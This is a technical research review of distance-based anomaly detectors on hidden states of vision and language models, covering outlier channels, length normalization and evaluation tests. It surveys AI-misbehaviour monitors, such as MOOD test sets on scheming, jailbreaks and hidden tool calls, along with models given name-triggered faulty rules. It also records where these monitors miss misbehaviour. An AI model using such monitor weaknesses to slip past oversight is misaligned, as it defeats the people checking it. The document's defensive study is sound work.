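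The rule has limited theoretical support. A low product predicts good detection across models, yet within one model the rule usually picks the $\beta$ with the highest product. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern across models need not determine the best $\beta$ within one. They link the choice of $\beta$ to the variance of the log score on normal data. A formula based on $m$, $s$ and the shape of the variance spectrum had a median rank correlation of about 0.54 with that variance, but agreement differed greatly between models.

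The study tested only vision transformers, always with ImageNet as the normal data, so it provides no evidence about convolutional networks or language models. The slope could also miss extreme variance in a few outlier channels, the problem that matters most in a language model. In a spectrum of 4,096 variances that falls by a factor of 20,000 from largest to smallest, multiplying the largest variance by a million would change the fitted slope by only about 0.2 percent. Anyone using the rule would need to check the outlier channels separately. Computing the slope also requires either class labels or treating all trusted data as one class.

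### How the three kinds of network differ

A classic convolutional network such as ResNet50 applies small filters across an image, which gives a grid of positions with many channels at each. Batch normalization then rescales each channel:

$$y_j=\gamma_j\,\frac{x_j-m_j}{s_j}+b_j.$$

After training, the mean $m_j$, the standard deviation $s_j$ and the learned constants $\gamma_j$ and $b_j$ are all fixed, so batch normalization resembles the standardization a detector's builder might apply. A huge value in one channel doesn't affect how batch normalization scales the other channels, whereas under RMSNorm it shrinks all the other values.

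ResNet50 also applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and averages each channel over the final grid. For a standard 224-pixel image, the grid has 49 positions, so a value of 1,000 at one position adds about 20 to the average. In a language model, the contribution depends on the number of tokens.

| | Classic convolutional network | Vision transformer | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
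| Normalization | By channel, with fixed statistics | By token | By token |
| Features can be negative | No, because of ReLU | Yes | Yes |
| Vector the detector usually reads | Average over a fixed grid | Class token or average over patches | Last token or average over tokens |
| Input length | Fixed | Usually fixed | Variable |
| Classes in the trusted data | Usually | Usually | Often none |

Like transformers, ResNets add each block's output to a running sum. But they apply ReLU after each addition, and learned filters mix the channels between stages. Therefore, no single channel runs from the first layer to the last the way one does in a transformer's residual stream.

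The contrast is less clear in newer convolutional networks. ConvNeXt normalizes across channels at each position, much as a transformer does for each token, while EfficientNetV2 keeps batch normalization. Length normalization helped both by about the same amount, so batch normalization alone can't explain the weak results for ResNets.

Normalizing the vector does not solve the problem of variable text length. In the toy model, averaging all tokens gives a value of about 50 in the spiking channel for a 20-token text and 5 for a 200-token text. Scaling each vector to unit length changes these values to 0.96 and 0.74. The vectors differ in direction as well as norm because averaging over more tokens shrinks the spike faster than it shrinks the noise.

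### Massive activations in vision transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Many add a class token, whose final state feeds the classifier. Like language transformers, they have a residual stream and per-token normalization. Like convolutional image models, they usually take inputs of a fixed size and are often trained with class labels.

Some vision transformers also have massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues examined large models from three families, CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. CLIP and DINOv2 had fewer than four massive activations per image, in fixed channels but on different patches in different images. MAE had none, though its channel 927 was large on every token. In CLIP, massive activations first appeared in layer 13, much later than in most language models. Setting the two largest to zero sharply reduced classification accuracy,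 while replacing them with their averages made almost no difference, as in LLaMA2.

A detector that averages patches therefore can't exclude the spikes by position and has to find them by their values in the known channels. Register tokens, which are extra learned tokens added to the input that correspond to no part of the image, can make this easier. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the massive activations appeared only on the third of its four registers, so leaving out that register removes them all. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the states of every register at every layer with their averages over 10,000 images, and accuracy stayed at 87.0 percent, so ignoring the registers should lose little information about the image.

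Müller and Hein used the vectors just before the classifier, so the vision results don't prove that length normalization works despite massive activations. Those vectors come from the end of the network, usually after a final normalization, and many come from the class token instead of a patch. A detector that reads patches in the middle layers of CLIP or DINOv2 would have to handle much larger values.

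### Outlier channels in convolutional networks

The evidence on convolutional networks is indirect. Fahradyan and colleagues saw activations grow gradually in one such network, but this does not show that a few channels dominate its final feature vector.

ReAct (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) clips activations at an upper limit before the last layer computes its outputs. Müller and Hein combined it with the energy score, which measures confidence from those outputs. Clipping lowered FPR95 by 12 to 17 points for the three EfficientNets, which suggests that large activations had distorted their scores. For the three ordinary ResNets, it raised FPR95 from between 82 and 96 percent to more than 99 percent, which is worse than the 95 percent expected from random guessing. For the contrastive ResNet50, it lowered FPR95 from 47.3 to 42.1 percent.

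Even the EfficientNet results do not show that these networks have outlier channels. Anomalous images might produce unusually large values in channels that are small on normal images, and clipping would help then too. The energy score is also not a distance-based detector. Settling the question would require computing each channel's share of the variance in these networks, as Timkey and van Schijndel did for language models.

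### How an outlier channel spoils the remedy

The argument in this part is a derivation, not an experimental result. In the last layer of XLNet, one of 768 channels has a mean of 180 while the others average close to zero. If each of the others has a variance of 1, the norm is about

$$\sqrt{180^2+767}\approx 182.$$

When one channel is much larger than the rest, length normalization divides every other channel by roughly that channel's magnitude. If the large value were constant, this would do no harm, because all vectors would shrink by nearly the same factor. But if it varies from token to token, its variation spreads to all the other channels.

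Suppose this channel's standard deviation is 18, or 10 percent of its mean, and an anomaly shifts each of the other channels by half a standard deviation. Without length normalization, the anomaly raises the squared Mahalanobis distance by 192, which is 4.9 times the standard deviation of normal scores. With normalization, variation in this channel makes the ordinary channels sometimes 10 percent larger and sometimes 10 percent smaller. Normal scores then vary about four times as much, and the anomaly stands out by only 1.2 standard deviations. Normalization here introduces the kind of variation in scale that Müller and Hein used it to remove.

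A rare spike is worse. In the toy model, an ordinary token has a norm of about 64, while the rare token, with its spike of 1,000, has a norm of about 1,002. Normalization therefore shrinks the rare token's ordinary channels about 16 times more than an ordinary token's. If the builder fits one covariance matrix to all tokens, the squared distances change as follows.

| | Ordinary token | Rare token |
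|---|---:|---:|
| Exact Mahalanobis, raw vectors | 4,095 | 4,222 |
| Exact Mahalanobis, normalized vectors | 4,127 | 140 |

The rare token now looks far more normal than any other. Differences in its ordinary channels count about 1/245 as much as in other tokens, so a change that would add 400 to another token's squared distance adds less than 2 to the rare token's.

RMSNorm has the same effect inside LLaMA2-7B. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in layer 3 it turned the first token and the period into vectors with two clearly nonzero entries. If a token has the model's average massive activations of 2,557 and −1,507, dividing by its norm turns them into 0.86 and −0.51, and an ordinary value of 0.2 into 0.00007. A detector that reads the normalized input to a block has this problem even if its builder never adds a normalization step.

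Dividing each channel by its own standard deviation before normalizing vector length largely prevents the damage. In the toy model, the rare token's ordinary channels then shrink only 1.02 times as much as other tokens'. In the XLNet example, the large channel's mean becomes 10 and its standard deviation becomes 1, so it no longer dominates the norm.

### The difficulty with a single trusted class

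Standardization also centres the trusted data on zero, and this can cause a separate failure in detectors with no classes. Length normalization then puts every vector on a sphere around that centre. Each channel's variance becomes roughly $1/d$, so the squared diagonal Mahalanobis distance is approximately

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{z_j^2}{1/d}=d\,\lVert z\rVert^2=d$$

for every input. Suppose that each of 4,096 channels lies three standard deviations from its mean. Before length normalization the squared distance is about 36,864. Afterwards it is about 4,096, the same as for a typical trusted example, and the detector is blind to a large anomaly.

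Image classifiers avoid this because the detector compares each vector with 1,000 class means that point in different directions, and because Müller and Hein normalize the vectors without centring them first. Full Mahalanobis distance also keeps some information when channels correlate, since an anomaly can break the correlations without changing the vector's length.

For a diagonal detector with one trusted class, the builder can divide by the standard deviations without subtracting the means. The trusted data then usually share a direction, and the distance can measure how far a new input's direction differs from it. If the channel means are all close to zero, as in the toy model, there is no shared direction. The half-standard-deviation anomaly in the toy model raises an ordinary token's norm from 64 to about 72, and full normalization removes that difference. In this case, $\beta=0.5$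 or no length normalization would work better.

### Evidence from language models

A brief search found no test of Mahalanobis distance on a language model's hidden states with and without length normalization. Neither Min and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues divide by the vector's norm in the distances they define. Johnston and colleagues compared the usual Mahalanobis distance with a version restricted to the leading principal components, but neither version normalizes length.

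Cosine distance, which ignores vector length, nearly matched Mahalanobis distance when Liu and colleagues tested LLaMA models without fine-tuning. Direction alone can therefore be enough to detect unfamiliar topics, at least from the last token of the last layer. This is the closest evidence on normalization, but Liu and colleagues did not test a covariance matrix fitted to normalized vectors.

Before trying length normalization on a language model, the builder can use held-out trusted data to check whether the norm correlates with the anomaly score. If it doesn't, there is little to gain from normalizing. The builder can also use this data to measure how much of the squared norm comes from the largest channel, separately for each type of token. If one channel accounts for most of it, the builder should rescale the channels first or skip length normalization.

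## Testing whether the corrected score detects the anomaly

A high AUROC after correction can still come from differences in text length, format or topic. To test whether the score detects the anomaly itself, the builder needs a sample of anomalous inputs and a sample of normal ones, neither used to fit the detector. If the builder uses the anomalous inputs to choose settings, the final measurement needs a fresh sample.

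### Compare the detector with simple scores

The first test pits the detector against three much simpler scores:

- how far a text's token count lies from the trusted median, on a logarithmic scale
- how far the vector's norm lies from its trusted median
- a Mahalanobis distance computed from the outlier channels alone

Suppose the length score has an AUROC of 0.90 and the detector has 0.91. The detector may still have found the anomaly, but we can't tell from this test set. If the length score is near 0.5 and the detector is at 0.90, a simple length effect can't explain the result. A length or norm score far below 0.5 is also a warning, because the two groups still differ, but in the opposite direction.

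A high score from the outlier channels alone may reflect the anomaly or something that happens to accompany it. Matching the inputs, as described below, helps distinguish the two.

### Plot each channel's contribution

Squared Mahalanobis distance splits into one term per channel:

$$c_j(x)=(x_j-\mu_j)\,\big[\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\big]_j,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{d}c_j(x)=D_{\text{Mahal}}(x)^2.$$

The builder averages $c_j$ over the anomalous inputs, subtracts its average over the normal ones, and plots the difference for every channel. In the toy model, an anomaly of half a standard deviation raises the average $c_j$ of each of the 4,095 ordinary channels from 1 to 1.25 and doesn't change that of the odd channel, so the plot is flat across the ordinary channels. If two or three known outlier channels account for most of the difference, the removal and matching tests are needed. When channels are correlated,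 individual terms can be negative, so it is safer to sum them within each correlated group.

A second plot should cover only the normal inputs with the highest scores, because those inputs set the threshold. If an outlier channel contributes most of their distance, it raises the threshold and lowers recall, even when AUROC is high.

### Remove the outlier channels and refit

Next, the builder deletes the outlier channels from the recorded vectors, refits the detector and its threshold, and repeats the test. As a baseline, the builder does the same several times with an equal number of randomly chosen channels.

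| Effect of removing the outlier channels | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Detection improves, random removal has no effect | The outlier channels hid the anomaly |
| Nothing changes | They neither help nor harm this score |
| Detection gets worse, even on matched inputs | They contain information about the anomaly |
| Detection gets worse only on unmatched inputs | They reflected a confounder |

With exact Mahalanobis distance, the test should show little change, because one channel normally supplies about $1/d$ of the squared distance in $d$ dimensions. That result is little evidence about a Euclidean or cosine detector on the same vectors, so the builder should run the test separately for each score. The builder should also test standardization and clipping one at a time to find out which step mattered.

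Small differences in AUROC between the two detectors may be noise. With 500 normal and 500 anomalous inputs, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.014. Resampling the inputs and recomputing both AUROCs on each resample shows whether a difference persists. Recall at a false alarm rate of 1 percent is even noisier than AUROC, because the threshold depends on the five highest of the 500 normal scores.

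### Match length and format

For each anomalous input, the builder looks for a normal one with nearly the same token count and the same source, chat template and final token. If the AUROC falls to 0.5 on these pairs, the earlier result probably came from a difference that the matching removed. An unmatched test can be badly misleading. For example, the toy detector that averages raw tokens, when fitted on 200-token texts, separates 20-token texts from 200-token ones almost perfectly, although neither group contains an anomaly.

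When the anomaly is an insertion, such as a trigger phrase or a hidden instruction, a harmless insertion of the same length in the same place is a better control. Matching on length can remove part of a real signal, since some jailbreaks rely on long role-play. Results with and without matching are both worth reporting.

### Include harmless but unusual inputs

The test set also needs inputs that are unusual but harmless, such as other languages, code, tables, poems and very short requests. The builder measures how often the detector flags each kind at the threshold that will be used in practice. A detector that flags 40 percent of the anomalies and 40 percent of these harmless inputs is responding to unusual inputs in general and doesn't separate the anomalies from the rest. The builder should keep some kinds out of the trusted data until the final test, because adding examples of one kind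 may not reduce false alarms on another.

### Tell the causes of failure apart

When the detector misses the anomaly, training a supervised classifier on the same vectors helps to find out why. The classifier should use matched inputs, since a confounder can affect its results as easily as it can affect a distance.

| Cause | Labelled classifier | Correcting the outliers | Normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
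| Outliers | Succeeds | Helps | High scores concentrate on certain tokens or lengths |
| Absent signal | Fails | Doesn't help | Score as expected |
| Too little trusted data | Succeeds, given enough labels | Helps little | New ones score well above those used for fitting |
| Harmless shift | Succeeds | Doesn't help | Those from new sources score high |

Several causes can act at once. If the classifier succeeds and every other check finds no problem, the anomaly may lie along directions in which trusted data vary a lot, where Mahalanobis distance gives it little weight.

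None of the studies discussed next compares the same detector with and without an outlier correction, so they don't isolate the effect of outliers. Their results still make some causes more likely than others.

### The MOOD benchmark

Feng and colleagues built Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD) to test monitors on misbehaviour absent from their training data. They trained their guard models on 85,164 labelled conversations and checked that these contained almost no examples of the seven kinds of failure in the test sets. They fitted the Mahalanobis detector to the guard model's final hidden layer, using only safe conversations. The table shows the share of conversations flagged by the monitor built on Gemma 2 9B when its threshold is set to flag 1 percent of ordinary safe conversations.

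| Test set | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Unsafe conversations of the familiar kind | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Average of these eight sets | 38.8% | 44.8% |
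| Harmless Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% |

The published average includes the familiar kind of unsafe conversation. Over the seven unforeseen kinds alone, recall rose from 31.3 to 38.1 percent. The average over all eight sets rose by between 2.6 and 7.6 points for all six guard models tested. But the Gemma monitor flagged nearly every harmless Swahili conversation and missed 98 percent of the insecure code, so distance from the trusted data is a poor guide to harm here. The twenty Swahili examples cut the share of Swahili conversations flagged to 7.6 percent without lowering average recall. The benchmark has only this one set of unusual but harmless conversations, so it is unclear whether the monitor would also flag harmless conversations in another unfamiliar language.

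The monitor adds the two scores as $S_{\text{guard}}+\lambda S_{\text{distance}}$. Feng and colleagues choose the largest $\lambda$ that doesn't reduce recall on unsafe conversations of the familiar kind. An erratic distance score therefore gets a small $\lambda$, and the monitor behaves much like the guard model alone. They don't report recall for the distance score alone, so its failures are hard to see.

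An appendix compares ways of turning a conversation into one vector. The figures are the combined monitor's average recall over the same eight sets.

| Source of the hidden states | Mean over tokens | Maximum per channel | Last token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretrained Gemma 2 9B | 39.3% | 40.0% | 39.4% |
| Trained guard model | 39.3% | 40.6% | 44.8% |

The last token beats the mean only in the guard model, whose training adjusts that token's hidden state to separate safe from unsafe conversations. Feng and colleagues give this training as one reason for the result. In the pretrained model, the two are practically equal, whereas the last token should win there too if massive activations were the main problem with averaging. The comparison suggests that the signal in the vector mattered more than the outliers, although a small $\lambda$ could hide differences between weak scores.

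Another appendix varies the threshold. With 0.5 percent of safe conversations flagged, the distance raised average recall only from 33.7 to 34.9 percent. With 2 percent flagged, it raised recall from 44.1 to 56.3. A small group of safe conversations with very large distances would produce this pattern, and outlier channels are one possible source of such a group. Another explanation is that the researchers tuned $\lambda$ at 1 percent. (At 1 percent, the same appendix gives 43.1 instead of the 44.8 in the main results, so the size of the headline gain is itself uncertain.)

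Feng and colleagues plot token counts and reading difficulty to rule out surface features, and the training and test distributions overlap considerably. This makes a simple length effect less likely, but overlapping distributions can still differ enough to help a detector. The recall of a length-only score would have been more informative. They also mention no shrinkage, ridge or length normalization for the distance, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess at choices that can change the score a lot.

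### "Quirky" models

The models of Johnston and colleagues answer correctly for Alice-like names and follow a faulty rule for Bob-like ones. The questions cover arithmetic, city populations, hemispheres, science, sentiment and logical inference between sentences. The trusted data pair the easiest quarter of the questions with four Alice-like names, and the test data pair the hardest quarter with twelve new names of each type. Even normal test questions are therefore harder than the trusted ones and use new names, so the experiment includes a harmless shift.

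The work grew out of two research updates from EleutherAI, which two of the three researchers belong to. In the first, on Mistral 7B, Mahalanobis distance on hidden states reached an average AUROC of 0.871 when combined across layers, while a version limited to the leading principal components reached 0.796. Outlier channels could cause this drop by filling the leading components, but an anomaly in low-variance directions could also cause it. The update doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

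The later paper compares more detectors on two models.

| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hidden states | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Hidden states | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis | not tested | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Diagonal Mahalanobis | not tested | 0.729 |
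| Sparse autoencoder | Count of new features | not tested | 0.737 |
| Hidden states | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The local outlier factor compares how densely trusted examples surround a new point with how densely they surround its neighbours. Attribution features estimate how much the model's answer would change if its attention heads gave average outputs. Quantum entropy combines Mahalanobis distance with the direction in which the test data vary most after whitening. This score needs a batch of unlabelled test inputs, so it can't detect an anomaly the first time one appears.

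No detector worked on every model and task. The average AUROC across detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 on the arithmetic tasks for both models. On the other tasks, it ranged from 0.415 to 0.529 for Llama, which is close to guessing, and from 0.488 on sentiment to 0.909 on city populations for Mistral.

Some of these failures have causes unrelated to outliers. Llama never properly learned the two behaviours on the science, inference and hemisphere questions, so there was little or nothing to detect. In the science questions, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99 percent of the easy examples and "false" for more than 99 percent of the hard ones. A detector fitted on the easy questions could therefore react to the change in the correct answer, regardless of the name.

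The results on population and sentiment are harder to explain, because Llama behaved differently for the two types of name on those tasks, yet the average AUROCs were still 0.494 and 0.528. On sentiment, some attribution-based detectors did substantially better than those based on hidden states, according to EleutherAI's second update. The model's computation therefore contained some usable signal that distances between hidden states did not capture.

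Too little data may also have contributed. For one of the other detectors, Johnston and colleagues had to project the hidden states onto fewer dimensions because the datasets were small relative to the number of channels. But the same methods were nearly perfect on arithmetic, so the shortage didn't prevent detection where the signal was strong.

On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 on questions where both rules give the same answer and 0.790 where the answers differ, so the detector was responding to more than wrong answers. It may have responded to the use of the faulty rule or to the type of name, but the experiment can't separate these because the name determines the rule.

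### Evidence from sparse autoencoders and normalizing flows

EleutherAI tested two detectors that represent hidden states differently, and both gave results close to those of raw Mahalanobis distance. If outlier channels were the main obstacle, both should have done better. One used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are nonzero. The other used a normalizing flow, a learned, reversible transformation trained here to turn hidden states into independent coordinates of equal variance. The flow's results were close to those of Mahalanobis distance on each individual dataset.

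The most informative of these scores is the number of new features, meaning those that are active on a test input but were never active on the trusted data. It ignores the size of each feature, so a huge one adds no more than a tiny one. Across tasks and layers, its AUROC correlated at 0.99 with that of raw Mahalanobis distance. Outliers could explain this agreement only if they damaged both scores in the same places. An absent or weak signal in the hidden states is a simpler explanation.

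Raw Mahalanobis distance already corrects for channels that are consistently large, so the comparison is not evidence about Euclidean or cosine scores. The new features can also retain the outliers, because they come from the same hidden states and autoencoders usually minimize squared reconstruction error, which gives large channels priority. Still, outlier channels were probably not the main limit on how well Mahalanobis distance performed in these experiments.

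EleutherAI offers a different explanation, which is that the Alice and Bob groups lay closer together in Llama than in Mistral. It measures their separation as

$$S=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of both groups together. The separation predicted AUROC well. Johnston and colleagues found no good detector where $S$ was below 0.01, and few poor ones where it was above 0.1.

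However, outlier channels can distort $S$ itself, because the trace adds up raw variances. In the version of the toy model where one channel has a variance of 1,000,000 on every token, an anomaly of half a standard deviation in each of the other 4,095 channels gives $S\approx 0.001$, yet exact Mahalanobis distance detects it easily. After standardization, $S$ is about 0.24. A low $S$ on raw hidden states therefore doesn't prove that the signal is weak. Recomputing $S$ on standardized channels would be an easy check, and a large rise in Llama would make outliers a possible explanation again.

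After these results, EleutherAI gave the work a lower priority. It noted that its detectors had failed on some tasks where Llama was clearly behaving unusually.

### Distances on sparse features

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) used far more trusted data in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, about 206,000 safe examples per model. They recorded the final token of the model's response at a middle-to-late layer and trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. Their simplest detector groups the safe examples into clusters and keeps only the 25 to 400 features that are active most often. It then measures the L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) between a new input and the nearest cluster centre. A second detector learns a set of features for each cluster and measures how badly they reconstruct the hidden state.

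The table gives average AUROCs for detecting harmful content, toxic language and adversarial attacks. The last column shows results for a linear classifier trained on labeled raw hidden states.

| Model | Raw Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | Sparse L1 | Sparse reconstruction | Labelled classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.756 | 0.780 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.959 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.892 | 0.881 | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.988 |
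| LLaMA3-8B | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.985 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.985 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.901 | 0.861 | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.961 |

The labelled classifier and raw Mahalanobis distance use the same vectors, so a missing signal can't explain the gap between them. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results on Qwen2-1.5B to the quality of its representations, but the classifier scores 0.959 using those representations, which means they do separate the classes. Part of the separation may come from format, however, because the safe examples include mathematics and programming tasks, while the unsafe ones come from three safety benchmarks. Comparing unsafe responses only with safe ones from the same benchmark would be a fairer test.

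In the published averages for the five larger models, with all sparse features kept, L1 distance to the nearest cluster centre scored 0.860 and Euclidean (L2) distance scored 0.806. Euclidean distance squares differences, which gives a few large features more influence, so the gap is consistent with large values harming Euclidean scores. The comparison is rough, though, because the two detectors may also differ in their number of clusters. Raw Mahalanobis distance scored higher than both, at 0.893. Keeping only the most frequent features raised the L1 score to 0.904.

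That selection helped mainly in two models, raising GPT-oss-20B from 0.781 to 0.900 and Gemma-4-26B from 0.766 to 0.856. It is the closest these studies come to a removal test. But it removes autoencoder features rather than hidden-state channels, and it chooses them because they are rarely active, regardless of their size.

Of the six models, GPT-oss-20B is the most likely to have an outlier problem in raw Mahalanobis distance. Its hidden states have by far the largest typical magnitude, and a Gaussian mixture fitted to standardized channels beat Mahalanobis distance on this model by 0.082. The mixture also ignores correlations and uses several centres, so standardization may not explain the improvement. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the trusted data, also used standardized channels and reached only 0.850.

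For raw Mahalanobis distance, Chen and colleagues tried ridges from 0.00001 to 0.1, and the smallest worked best on all six models. This is plausible because they used about 165,000 examples for fitting. In a model with 4,096 channels, that is roughly 40 examples per channel, so estimation error should raise the squared distances of new normal inputs by only about 2.5 percent, and strong regularization could do more harm than good. The result doesn't apply to a detector fitted on 200 examples. The researchers also selected settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples that a builder may not have.

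Shifts in harmless text still caused many false alarms, even with this much data. With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of ordinary safe inputs, the sparse L1 detector flagged between 12 and 92 percent of inputs from two harmless datasets it had not seen, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues then adjusted the scores cluster by cluster, using labels for 1 percent of the unsafe examples and 1 percent of these harmless ones, and the rate fell to at most 4.1 percent. However, they tested the adjusted detector on new examples from the same two datasets, so a third kind of harmless text could raise the false alarm rate again.
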